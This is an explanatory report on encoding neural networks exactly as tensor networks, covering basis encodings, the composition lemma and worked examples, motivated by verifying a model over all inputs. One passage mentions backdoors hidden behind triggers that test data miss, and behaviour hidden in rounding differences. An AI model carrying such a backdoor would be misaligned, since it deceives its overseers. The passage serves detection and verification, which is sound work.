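# Neural networks written exactly as tensor networks, and whether this makes them interpretable

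## What is a tensor network, and why write a neural network as one?

A tensor network is a set of small arrays of numbers that share indices and together represent one much larger array. Physicists devised tensor networks to describe many interacting particles, and mathematicians arrived at them independently while working with functions of many variables. Some neural networks can also be written exactly as tensor networks. The large array then contains either the neural network's output for every possible input or the coefficients that determine those outputs. This has interested interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained neural networks arrive at their answers.

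A neural network is made of simple units called neurons. A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. With weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 4, the sum is 2 and the neuron outputs 2; with inputs 1 and 4, the sum is −2 and it outputs 0. This output is called the neuron's activation. A layer is a group of neurons that take the same inputs, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. Because people don't set the weights by hand, they don't know in advance what any one of them is for, and a large language model has billions of weights.

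### Tensors and contraction

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index, a matrix has two, and a stack of matrices of the same size has three. In *A tensor network formalism for neuro-symbolic AI*, Goessmann, Schütte and colleagues (2026) attach a named variable with finitely many states to each index. This saves a good deal of bookkeeping, because when two tensors share a variable, its name identifies which indices belong together.

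A one-hot vector marks the state of such a variable. It has one entry per state, a 1 for the actual state and 0 everywhere else. Take a variable with the states 0, 1, 2 and 3, and store the squares of these numbers as the vector (0, 1, 4, 9). The one-hot vector of state 3 is (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up, and out comes 9. Squaring is not a linear function of the number 3, but it is a linear function of the one-hot vector that marks it. The same goes for ReLU, or for any other function on finitely many states. So the nonlinear step inside a neuron does not stop anyone from writing a network in tensors, provided that every number in the network has only finitely many possible values. (A number stored in 16 bits has 65,536, which is finite, if inconveniently large.)

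Contracting a set of tensors means choosing which variables to keep open, then multiplying the tensors' matching entries and summing over all states of the other variables. This gives one number for each combination of states of the open variables. The small tensors being contracted are called the cores of the network.

A small case with three cores shows the procedure. Let X, Y and I be variables with the states 0 and 1. The core A(x, i) has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), the core B(y, i) has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 0), and the core c(i) is the vector (2, 1). Keep X and Y open and sum over I:

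T(x, y) = A(x, 0) · B(y, 0) · c(0) + A(x, 1) · B(y, 1) · c(1)

- T(0, 0) = 1·3·2 + 2·1·1 = 8
- T(0, 1) = 1·1·2 + 2·0·1 = 2
- T(1, 0) = 0·3·2 + 1·1·1 = 1
- T(1, 1) = 0·1·2 + 1·0·1 = 0

Without the vector c, this would be ordinary matrix multiplication, the most familiar contraction. Attaching the one-hot vector of state 0 to X selects the first row of T, (8, 2). Leaving no variable open gives 11, the sum of T's four entries.

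We can also get 11 without building T, which is why people use tensor networks. Summing A over x gives (1, 3), and summing B over y gives (4, 1). Combining these over I gives 1·4·2 + 3·1·1 = 11. This saves nothing when T has four entries, but when it has billions, it can turn an impossible computation into one that takes a second.

The pattern of sharing is a hypergraph, a graph whose edges may join any number of nodes. In the notation of Goessmann and colleagues, which we use from here on, the nodes are variables and each edge carries a core. The example has the nodes X, Y and I and the edges {X, I}, {Y, I} and {I}. Much of the literature instead draws the tensors as nodes and the shared indices as lines between them, a style that goes back to the physicist Roger Penrose in the early 1970s. *Tensor Networks Meet Neural Networks*, a survey by Wang, Pan and colleagues (2023), uses "hyperedge"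 for an index that several tensors share, which is a node in our notation.

### A star and a chain

Two shapes of tensor network come up often. A full array over ten variables X0 to X9, each with ten values, has 10¹⁰ entries.

The CP format (for "canonical polyadic") writes the array as a sum of products of vectors. It adds one hidden variable I with n states and gives each Xk a matrix Ak that links it to I:

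T(x0, …, x9) = Σ over i of A0(x0, i) · A1(x1, i) · … · A9(x9, i)

This is a star-shaped hypergraph, with I in the middle and ten edges {Xk, I}. Each value of i selects one column from each of the ten matrices, and the product of those columns is one term of the sum.

The tensor train is a chain with nine hidden variables, I0 to I8, each between two neighbours, instead of one in the middle. Its edges are {X0, I0}, {I0, X1, I1}, {I1, X2, I2} and so on up to {I8, X9}. Fixing the values of X0 to X9 turns the two end cores into vectors and the eight middle cores into matrices, and their product is the entry of the large array. The number of values that a shared index such as I0 can take is its bond dimension. Physicists call this format a matrix product state.

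If every hidden variable has n states, the CP format needs ten 10 × n matrices, or 100n entries. The tensor train needs two 10 × n matrices and eight n × 10 × n cores, or 20n + 80n² entries.

| Format | Numbers to store | n = 5 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full array | 10¹⁰ | 10,000,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 |
| CP format | 100n | 500 | 2,000 |
| Tensor train | 20n + 80n² | 2,100 | 32,400 |

Sums take less computation, just as the entries take less storage. In the CP format with n = 5, adding up all ten billion entries takes about 500 additions and multiplications. We sum each column of each matrix, multiply the ten sums that belong to the same i, and add the five products.

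But an arbitrary array does not fit into 500 or 32,400 numbers. Wang and colleagues stress that the savings depend on the array having suitable structure and on a good choice of format. *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models* (Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to turn any array into a tensor train, by repeatedly reshaping it into a matrix and splitting off one index with a singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into simpler ones and ranks their contributions by size. The result is exact, but the bond dimensions grow exponentially towards the middle of the chain. For ten variables of ten values with no structure to exploit, the middle bond dimension reaches 100,000, and each of the two cores beside it has 10¹⁰ entries, as many as the original array. To save memory, one has to drop the smaller singular values, which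 makes the chain an approximation.

Every array has an exact CP form for some n, but *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) notes that finding the smallest such n is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. For a fixed n, a best approximation may not exist. A small exact form therefore has to come from knowing how the array arose. For a neural network, we can learn this by inspecting its wiring.

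The cores of a chain are also not unique, which matters for anyone trying to interpret them. We can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between two neighbouring cores. The two cancel, so the large array stays exactly the same, but every number in both cores may change. Valverde and colleagues describe work that uses this gauge freedom to hide information about the training data by scrambling the cores without changing the function. An exact CP form, by contrast, is unique under a known condition on its matrices, apart from the order of the terms and the scaling of the vectors.

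### From spin chains to deep networks

The oldest decomposition is the sum of products, which Goessmann and colleagues trace to a 1927 paper by Hitchcock. Psychometricians, who analyse test scores and similar data, later developed such decompositions further. In physics, the joint state of many quantum particles is an array whose size grows exponentially with the number of particles. In 1987 Affleck and colleagues used a chain of small matrices to describe the lowest-energy states of certain one-dimensional chains of spins. White's algorithm of the early 1990s made such matrix chains practical by optimising them core by core. Numerical mathematicians found the same format independently, and Oseledets named it the tensor train in 2011.

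Deep learning researchers became interested in tensor networks in the mid-2010s. In 2015, Novikov and colleagues stored the weights of ordinary neural network layers as tensor trains to reduce the number of parameters. A year later, Stoudenmire and Schwab trained a tensor train directly to recognise handwritten digits, with no neural network involved. Around the same time, Cohen and colleagues used tensor decompositions to show that some functions that a deep network of moderate size can represent would need an exponentially large shallow network.

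Levine, Yakira and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning and Quantum Entanglement*, connected the two traditions. They showed that a type of image-recognition network is exactly a tensor network if it multiplies neighbouring values where the usual kind applies ReLU and picks maxima. They used this to prove that how strongly such a network can relate two regions of an image depends on the narrowest cut through the graph between those regions, and so on the widths of the layers. For ordinary networks with ReLU, they had only experiments, which pointed the same way. Researchers can still prove things about altered networks but only run tests on ordinary ones.

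### Exact encoding, polynomial architectures and compression

The phrase "tensor networks for neural networks" can now refer to at least three different projects, and results from one often don't apply to the others.

Exact encoding rewrites a computation on finitely many states without changing it. Goessmann and colleagues write the computation as an array of zeros and ones, called its basis encoding, and split that array into cores that follow the computation's steps. They aim to bring neural networks, logic and probability into one notation. The large array and the network of cores represent the same function, so they agree on every input.

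Polynomial architectures change the network instead. If a layer only multiplies and adds, its output is a polynomial in its input, and the coefficients of a polynomial form a tensor. The inputs can then be any real numbers. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies layers that multiply two linear maps of the input and apply no other nonlinearity, so a three-index tensor describes each layer completely. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) extends the idea to several layers with χ-nets, which run as deep neural networks but can be described exactly as tree-shaped tensor networks. The χ-nets built so far are small. Stoudenmire and Schwab's digit recogniser is also a polynomial architecture, since its output is linear in each of its input features.

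Compression takes an ordinary trained network and makes it smaller. *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (Hamreras, Singh and Orús, 2025) defines this as reshaping the weight matrices into tensors with more indices and approximating those tensors with small tensor networks. A 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix has about a million entries, but splitting it into two cores with a bond dimension of 16 reduces that to 32,768. The smaller network computes a different function from the original, and its makers hope that the difference does little harm. Only the weight matrices become tensor networks. The nonlinear functions between them are unchanged, so the network as a whole is not a tensor network.

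Huang and Kileel (2026), in *Tensor Network Structured Neural Networks*, apply the label even more broadly, to networks in which the data passed between layers are tensor networks and the layers update the cores with nonlinear functions. This is a way to handle very large inputs and outputs, not to interpret a model.

This report covers exact encoding and polynomial architectures. Most of the literature is about efficiency, so compression matters here mainly because it can be confused with these topics. Tarasov and colleagues survey tensor methods for language models from tokenization to deployment. They rank interpretability among the least developed uses and say that nearly all the work on it is recent. In their account, tensors help with interpretability by describing a model in a way that makes its structure visible, not by making it faster.

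### Asking about all inputs

The argument for such a description is that current interpretability methods mostly approximate the model and mostly examine it on sample inputs.

The activations of a trained network are hard to read directly, so researchers train a second, simpler model to approximate the network's internals, and study that instead. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rebuilds a layer's activations from a few features at a time, many of which a person can name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, examines what such a stand-in can prove. Two networks can produce the same outputs by different internal algorithms, so the stand-in may miss some of the original's mechanisms and add others of its own. If a search finds no deceptive mechanisms in the stand-in, this shows only that the stand-in has none that the search could detect,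 which is a weak guarantee about the original.

The other gap is that researchers usually check a claim about a network by running the network on a sample of data and comparing outputs or activations. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, give the example of backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the test data do not contain the trigger, a clean model and a tampered one look alike, however many examples the researchers try.

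An exact tensor would close both gaps in principle. It is the model's own function written out, rather than a stand-in for it, and a sum over an index covers every state of a variable, including states that never occur in a test set. For example, suppose a network has finitely many possible inputs and we want to know whether any of them leads to a certain output. We can write the network as an array that holds a 1 wherever an input and output belong together and a 0 elsewhere. Selecting the output with a one-hot vector and summing over all inputs then gives the number of inputs that lead to it. If that number is zero, no possible input produces the output.

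Writing a neural network exactly as a tensor network requires finitely many states or, for continuous inputs, giving up the usual activation functions. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues consider the latter trade-off fundamental because they see no efficient way to compare today's standard networks over all inputs. An exact form may still be hard to interpret. Tarasov and colleagues warn that the factors of a decomposed language model do not automatically correspond to topics, grammatical roles or anything else a person would recognise.

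Size is the more immediate obstacle. A 28 × 28 image whose pixels are each black or white has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, a number with 237 digits. The exact array for even the simplest classifier of such images has at least that many entries. The array is well defined but too large to write down, so any analysis of it has to use the cores.

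## How does a basis encoding turn a discrete computation into a tensor?

Each core in the exact approach encodes one step of a computation, such as a logic gate or a neuron. Goessmann and colleagues build every core by the same rule, the basis encoding. It produces a table of zeros and ones that pairs each possible input to the step with its output.

Let q be a function whose input x and output y have finitely many possible states. Its basis encoding β has the entry β(y, x) = 1 if q(x) = y, and 0 otherwise. The definition that Goessmann and colleagues give is a sum over all inputs:

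β[Y, X] = Σ over x of e_q(x)[Y] ⊗ e_x[X]

Here e_x and e_q(x) are the one-hot vectors of the state x and the output q(x). The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one array by every entry of the other. The tensor product of two one-hot vectors has a single 1, so each input x contributes one 1 to the sum, at the position indexed by x and q(x). If the input consists of several variables, e_x is the tensor product of their one-hot vectors, which also has a single 1.

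For the logic gate NOT, this gives a 2 × 2 matrix:

| NOT | X = 0 | X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = 1 | 1 | 0 |

AND and XOR ("one or the other, but not both") each have two inputs, so their encodings are 2 × 2 × 2 arrays. They are easier to read with the four input combinations side by side:

| (X0, X1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, Y = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
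| AND, Y = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR, Y = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR, Y = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each column of a gate's tensor contains exactly one 1, because a function gives exactly one output for each input. Summing over the output Y therefore gives 1 for every input. A table of conditional probabilities also sums to 1 over its outputs, and a basis encoding is such a table with every probability equal to 0 or 1.

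### Why truth values become vectors

It may seem wasteful to store a truth value as a vector of two numbers when a single 0 or 1 would do. The trouble is that contraction only multiplies and adds, so it is linear in each array that goes into it. A linear map always sends 0 to 0, but NOT has to send 0 to 1. As a formula, NOT is 1 − x, which is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. (AND would cause no trouble, since it is the product of its two inputs.)

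The one-hot vector of a truth value x is (1 − x, x). Its entries always add up to 1, which supplies the missing constant, and NOT swaps them. Control theorists use the same encoding. *State Feedback Control Design for Input-output Decoupling of Boolean Control Networks*, a 2023 paper, writes the pair in the opposite order, (x, 1 − x), and then expresses every Boolean function in linear form.

One-hot vectors made squaring linear in the introduction, and they do the same for any function q on finitely many states. They are the basis vectors (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, and a linear map can send each of these to any vector we choose. The basis encoding of q is the matrix that sends the one-hot vector of each x to the one-hot vector of q(x). When there are several input variables, the map is linear in the one-hot tensor of their joint state, and also in each variable's own vector if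 we hold the others fixed.

A basis encoding on its own is a lookup table. It lists the function's output for every input without simplifying the function, so it is no easier to understand than a printout of those outputs. The linear form is useful because it lets us combine lookup tables by contraction.

The idea is older than its use for neural networks. *Towards a Formal Distributional Semantics* (2013) represents the connectives of logic as tensors that act on two-entry truth vectors. *Tensor Networks in a Nutshell* (2017) turns a logic circuit into a tensor network by replacing each gate with its tensor. *Tensor networks in machine learning* (Sengupta, Adhikary and colleagues, 2022) describes splitting a Boolean function into gates as a special case of tensor decomposition, in which all entries are 0 or 1 and the factorisation is exact. Goessmann and colleagues state the rule for arbitrary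 finite sets.

### From inputs to outputs and back

We evaluate AND at X0 = 1 and X1 = 0 by contracting its encoding with the one-hot vectors of these inputs, (0, 1) and (1, 0). The result is the table's column for these inputs, (1, 0), which is the one-hot vector of the output 0.

We can also attach a vector to the output and leave the inputs open. Contracting AND with (0, 1), the one-hot vector of the output 1, gives the row 0, 0, 0, 1. This row is an indicator, with a 1 for every input that gives the chosen output and a 0 for every other input. For the output 0, the indicator is 1, 1, 1, 0. AND has no inverse function because three inputs share the output 0, but a single contraction finds all three.

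*Tensor network representations of discrete maximum entropy distributions via mean polytopes* (Goessmann and Eigel, 2026) uses the same fact for functions with numerical outputs. Each input has only one output, so the indicators of different outputs never overlap. We can therefore add the one-hot vectors of several outputs and contract once to mark every input that produces any of them. If a classifier scores each image from 0 to 9, the vector (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1) marks all images that score 8 or 9. Summing the entries of the result counts these images, as in the introduction.

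We can also fix some variables and leave the others open. For example, setting X0 to 1 in the XOR tensor and leaving X1 and Y open gives the matrix of NOT.

### Labels for arbitrary sets

Tensor indices run over 0, 1, 2 and so on, but a neuron works with numbers such as −1 or 0.25. An enumeration map pairs each index value of a variable with one element of a finite set, so that every element has exactly one label. To encode a function between two such sets, we look up the labels of each input and its output and put a 1 in the tensor entry at those indices. All other entries are 0.

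Take the neuron with weights 2 and −1 from the introduction, and allow only 0 and 1 as its inputs a and b. The weighted sum 2a − b can then be −1, 0, 1 or 2, so a variable S with four states is enough to store it. The enumeration map sends state 0 to −1, state 1 to 0, state 2 to 1 and state 3 to 2. After ReLU, only the values 0, 1 and 2 remain. With these values in place of their labels, the encoding of ReLU is:

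| ReLU | sum −1 | sum 0 | sum 1 | sum 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| output 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| output 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| output 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The order of the labels is arbitrary, and relabelling the outputs only reorders the rows. The array does not record that 1 lies between 0 and 2, so reading numbers off a basis encoding also requires the enumeration map.

An enumeration map can also spread one element over several variables. A whole number from 0 to 255 fits into one variable with 256 states or into eight two-state variables, one for each binary digit. The undivided array has the same number of entries either way, but binary digits let us split arithmetic into logic gates. *Tensor Network Computations That Capture Strict Variationality, Volume Law Behavior* (2024) does this for neural networks, building sums and products of binary numbers from small gate tensors and using polynomials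 for the activation functions.

### The composition lemma

The neuron first computes a sum and then applies ReLU. Its sum has this encoding:

| (a, b) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| sum 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sum 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| sum 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Contracting the two tables over S is ordinary matrix multiplication, with the ReLU matrix on the left. The first row of the ReLU matrix adds the rows for the sums −1 and 0, and the other two rows pick out the sums 1 and 2:

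| (a, b) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| output 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| output 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| output 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This is the basis encoding of the whole neuron. For example, it correctly maps the inputs (1, 0) to 2 and (0, 1) to 0.

Goessmann and colleagues prove, in the composition lemma, that the encoding of a composed function can always be built from the encodings of its parts. Suppose a function f feeds its input x to several inner functions f0, f1 and so on, then passes their results to an outer function h. Each inner result is assigned its own hidden variable. Contracting the encoding of h with the encodings of all the inner functions, summing over the hidden variables, gives the encoding of f.

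The two arrays are equal because they have the same column for every input x. For a given x, the encoding of each inner function reduces to the one-hot vector of its result. The contraction sums over every combination of the hidden variables' states, but a term is zero if any hidden variable differs from the result of its inner function. Only the term for the combination that the computation produces is nonzero. In that term, the encoding of h contributes the one-hot vector of h's output, which is f(x), so the contraction has the same column for x as the encoding of f.

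We can build XOR from other gates as (X0 OR X1) AND NOT (X0 AND X1). Three hidden variables hold the results of OR, the inner AND and NOT, so their states have eight combinations. For the input (1, 1), OR gives 1, the inner AND gives 1 and NOT gives 0. The other seven combinations contribute nothing, and the outer AND turns 1 and 0 into 0. The four cores have 8 + 8 + 4 + 8 = 28 entries, while the direct encoding of XOR has only 8, so splitting the tensor makes it bigger in this case. Splitting saves entries when a function has many inputs but each of its steps has few. Applying the lemma repeatedly extends it to any computation without loops, which Goessmann and colleagues state as a general decomposition theorem.

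In this example, X0 feeds both OR and the inner AND. Both cores attach to the same node of the hypergraph, so each term of the sum uses the same state of X0 in both places. Sharing the node matters when the inputs are uncertain. *Towards a Formal Distributional Semantics* notes that its gate tensors also accept probabilities. If X0 is true with probability 0.7 and X1 with probability 0.5, then contracting AND with (0.3, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.65, 0.35), which is correct for independent inputs. But if we use XOR to compare a fair coin toss with itself, contracting it with two separate copies of (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.5, 0.5), which wrongly assigns probability 0.5 to the toss differing from itself. Attaching both inputs of XOR to one shared node gives the correct result, (1, 0).

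### What "exact" means for a real network

A neural network program with a fixed number of inputs has a basis encoding, at least in principle, if it always gives the same output for the same input. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that such a program maps floating-point numbers to floating-point numbers. The usual machine learning libraries store each number in 32 bits by default, which allows at most 4.3 billion different values, and some specialised chips use 16 or 8 bits. The program therefore has finitely many possible inputs. Textbooks instead define a neural network as a function on the real numbers, and because there are infinitely many of these, no finite array can be that function's basis encoding.

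This encoding represents the program exactly, including its rounding errors. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that divides x by 1 + |x|. On the real numbers, its output never falls as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the input 15 gives 0.9375, while the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. A basis encoding of the program must include this dip, which is an advantage because people use the program, not the textbook function. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) treat the program and the function as fundamentally different mathematical objects and warn that an attacker can hide behaviour in the differences between them.

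The condition that the same input always gives the same output can fail in practice, because rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. In an example from Szász and colleagues, a computer that uses 64-bit numbers and rounds down gets 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ but 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. Companies that run large language models process many users' requests together in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the order of summation can change with the batch. The small differences grow from layer to layer and can change the text the model produces. *DiFR* (2025) notes that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to only some of their subnetworks, the choice of subnetworks can also depend on other users' requests.

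Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of operations. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got bit-identical outputs in 1,000 runs of the language model Qwen3-8B this way, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method that derives the order from the shape of the calculation alone, so the result is the same on different devices and for any batch size from 1 to 64. Engineers could also treat the rest of the batch and the order of summation as part of the input. The computation is then a function again, but a much larger one.

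Szász and colleagues instead define the network's value as the set of all outputs that can occur. An array of zeros and ones can store such sets, with several 1s in a column, but it is then no longer a basis encoding. The proof of the composition lemma also fails, because more than one term of the sum can be nonzero.

Variables with billions of states are impractical, so working with these tensors requires a network whose variables have far fewer. Quantisation produces one by rounding weights and activations to a small number of levels, which changes the function. Suppose our neuron with weights 2 and −1 receives the inputs 0.4 and 0.6. Its sum and output are both 0.2. If we first round each input to 0 or 1, the neuron receives 0 and 1, so its sum is −1 and its output is 0. The basis encoding reproduces the rounded neuron's output of 0 exactly, but the original neuron's output is 0.2.

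The encoding is exact only for the rounded model. A proof about the rounded model applies to the original only if someone separately bounds the difference between them. This bound is unnecessary if the rounded model is the one people use, or if training already produced a network with few levels, such as a binarized network, whose weights and activations take only two values. Whole-number levels can also be added in any order without changing the sum, as long as nothing overflows.

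### The size of a single neuron

Even after quantisation, the undivided tensor can be too large to store. A neuron that takes a 28 × 28 image with 256 levels of grey has 784 inputs with 256 states each, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ = 2⁶²⁷² possible images. Even if the neuron can only output 0 or 1, its basis encoding has 2⁶²⁷³ entries, a number with 1,889 digits. Storing only the positions of the 1s would not help, because there is a 1 for every image. By contrast, 784 weights and a threshold are enough to specify the neuron.

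Much smaller tasks have the same problem. By the formula of Goessmann and colleagues, the undivided encoding of addition has 2²⁵ entries (about 34 million) for two 8-bit whole numbers and 2⁹⁷ (about 1.6 × 10²⁹) for two 32-bit numbers. In *Invariant Subspace Approach to Boolean (Control) Networks*, Cheng, Zhang and Bi (2021) apply a similar encoding to networks of on/off variables, which biologists use to model gene regulation. They write the whole network as one matrix and put the practical limit at about 20 variables.

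A neuron can instead add its 784 weighted inputs to a running total one at a time. The composition lemma then replaces the single huge tensor with a chain of much smaller cores, one for each addition.

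## How does a network's wiring split the tensor into small pieces?

A running total splits a single neuron's tensor into small pieces. In a whole network, one neuron's output may feed hundreds of others, so we need a rule that works for any wiring. Goessmann and colleagues base their rule on the decomposition hypergraph, a diagram of how a function is composed of smaller functions. Its nodes are variables, and each edge is a step that computes the values of some nodes from the values of others.

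A directed hypergraph is a decomposition hypergraph if it meets four conditions:

- Each node carries a variable with finitely many states and an enumeration map that gives the meaning of each state.
- Each edge has at least one outgoing node and any number of incoming nodes, and carries a function that computes the outgoing values from the incoming ones.
- No node is an outgoing node of more than one edge.
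- There are no directed cycles, so following the edges forwards never leads back to the starting node.

The inputs of the whole function are the nodes that no edge computes, and its outputs are the nodes that no edge uses. A node can feed any number of edges, so the graph can include connections that skip a layer. An edge with no incoming nodes supplies a constant, such as a neuron's bias.

The last two conditions guarantee that every node has exactly one value for each input. Suppose an AND gate and an OR gate both computed the same node Y. For the input (0, 1), AND gives the one-hot vector (1, 0) and OR gives (0, 1). Contraction multiplies these entry by entry and gives (0, 0), but every column of a basis encoding must contain a 1. Cycles can leave a node with no consistent value or with two. If we feed the output of a NOT gate back into its input, contraction sums the diagonal of the NOT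 matrix and gives 0, because no truth value is its own negation. The same loop through a gate that copies its input gives 2, because both truth values are consistent. Recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back into themselves over time, therefore have to be unrolled first, with new nodes for each time step.

### The decomposition theorem

Theorem 4 of Goessmann and colleagues covers every function q that has a decomposition hypergraph. The basis encoding of q is the contraction of the basis encodings of all the edges, with only the inputs X and the outputs Y open:

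β_q[Y, X] = ⟨ β_e[X_out(e), X_in(e)] for every edge e ⟩ [Y, X]

Here X_in(e) and X_out(e) are the variables of the incoming and outgoing nodes of e, and the angle brackets stand for contraction. The composition lemma is the special case in which several inner functions feed one outer function.

The proof fixes an input x and at first keeps every other variable open, including the hidden ones. The claim is that the contraction then equals a tensor product of one-hot vectors, one for each node that is not an input, marking the value of that node when the computation runs on x. In other words, the array contains a single 1, whose position records the whole run. The proof is by induction on the number of edges:

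1. With one edge there is only one core. Its column for x holds the one-hot vectors of the edge's results, by the definition of a basis encoding.
2. With n + 1 edges, choose an edge whose outgoing nodes feed no other edge. One must exist, because otherwise we could follow the edges forwards forever, and in a finite hypergraph this means going round a cycle.
3. Remove that edge. The other n edges form a smaller decomposition hypergraph, so by the induction hypothesis their contraction is a product of one-hot vectors.
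4. Put the edge back. The one-hot vectors of its incoming nodes select one column of its core, and this column holds the one-hot vectors of its outgoing nodes. The product now covers every node.

(The printed proof puts the condition in step 2 on the edge's incoming nodes, but the argument needs it on the outgoing ones.)

Finally, we sum over the hidden variables. The entries of a one-hot vector add up to 1, so summing over a hidden variable removes its vector from the product. This leaves the one-hot vectors of the outputs, which form the column of β_q for x. Since x was arbitrary, the two arrays are equal.

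The proof doesn't depend on what the individual steps compute, so it applies to logic gates, neurons or the lines of a program. It gives no guarantee about the size of the cores.

### Adding numbers digit by digit

Goessmann and colleagues illustrate the theorem with addition as children learn it in school. Take two three-digit decimal numbers with the digits A2 A1 A0 and B2 B1 B0, where index 0 marks the units. Their sum has up to four digits, Y3 Y2 Y1 Y0. Two hidden variables, Z0 and Z1, hold the carries, and each has only the states 0 and 1. Three edges are enough:

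| Edge | Incoming | Outgoing | Entries in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | A0, B0 | Y0, Z0 | 10·10·10·2 = 2,000 |
| Tens | A1, B1, Z0 | Y1, Z1 | 10·10·2·10·2 = 4,000 |
| Hundreds | A2, B2, Z1 | Y2, Y3 | 10·10·2·10·10 = 20,000 |

For 478 + 356, the units give 8 + 6 = 14, so Y0 is 4 and Z0 is 1. The tens give 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so Y1 is 3 and Z1 is 1. The hundreds give 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so Y2 is 8 and Y3 is 0, and the sum is 834.

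The undivided encoding has ten variables with ten states each, so it has 10¹⁰ entries. The three cores have 26,000 in total. Most of these are in the hundreds core, but only because Y3, the leading digit of the sum, has ten states even though it is never more than 1. Giving Y3 two states reduces the total to 10,000.

Each further digit adds one core of 4,000 entries but multiplies the size of the undivided array by 1,000. For ten-digit numbers, the cores hold 54,000 entries in total, while the undivided array holds 10³¹. Adding two 32-bit numbers bit by bit takes 1,008 entries instead of 2⁹⁷.

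The pieces can be small because the carry is the only information that passes from one digit to the next, and it has two states no matter how many digits lie to its right.

### XOR and parity as neural networks

A small neural network follows the same pattern. Write [condition] for 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. Two inputs feed two hidden neurons, and these feed the output:

h1 = [x0 + x1 ≥ 1], h2 = [x0 + x1 ≥ 2], y = [h1 − h2 ≥ 1]

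| (x0, x1) | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is XOR. The decomposition hypergraph has one edge per neuron, and each of the three cores has 2·2·2 = 8 entries. The total is 24, which, as with the logic gates, is more than the 8 entries of the direct encoding. The output core has a column for h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, but this combination never occurs, because h2 = 1 requires a sum of at least 2, which also makes h1 = 1. Someone who studied only that core could not tell that the column is irrelevant.

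The parity of 20 bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Its basis encoding has 2²¹ entries, about 2.1 million. A chain of 19 XORs computes the same function, and each XOR is a core with 8 entries, so the chain has 152. Building each XOR from the three neurons above gives a network of 57 neurons with 456 entries.

A Boolean function can also be split without following the wiring. Goessmann and colleagues describe a CP form with one term for each combination of input values that makes a logical formula true. For "X0 or X1, but not X2", this gives three terms. Parity on 20 inputs is true for half of all combinations, so its CP form has 524,288 terms and about 21 million numbers, ten times as many as the unsplit basis encoding.

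### Neurons with many inputs

Theorem 4 splits a function only as finely as its edges do. If one edge represents a whole neuron, each additional binary input doubles the size of that edge's core. A neuron that takes a 3 × 3 patch of black and white pixels as input has nine inputs and one output, so its core has a manageable 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries. A threshold neuron with 100 binary inputs, which outputs 1 when its weighted sum reaches a fixed value, has a core of 2¹⁰¹ entries, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Large fan-in (the number of inputs to a neuron) is the method's weak point, and it is common in ordinary networks.

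The running total avoids this. Suppose all 100 weights are 1, so the neuron counts how many inputs are on and compares the count with a threshold. Let S_k be the count after k inputs. It has at most 101 possible values, so the core that links S_(k−1), X_k and S_k has at most 101·2·101 = 20,402 entries, and the hundred counting cores together have at most about 2 million. A last core with 202 entries applies the threshold. The count after k inputs has only k + 1 possible values, so the counting cores can be reduced to 686,800 entries in total, of which only 10,100 are ones.

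Some real networks come close to this case. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a binarized neuron that compares each input bit with the corresponding weight bit, counts the matches, and outputs 1 if at least half of the inputs match. The counting core for an input adds 1 when the input equals its weight. The paper's networks have 784 inputs for handwritten digits and 2,352 for traffic signs, so their largest counting cores would have about 1.2 million and 11 million entries. Stored in full, the cores would take up far more room than the weights, but they all follow one simple rule, so a program can generate them when it needs them.

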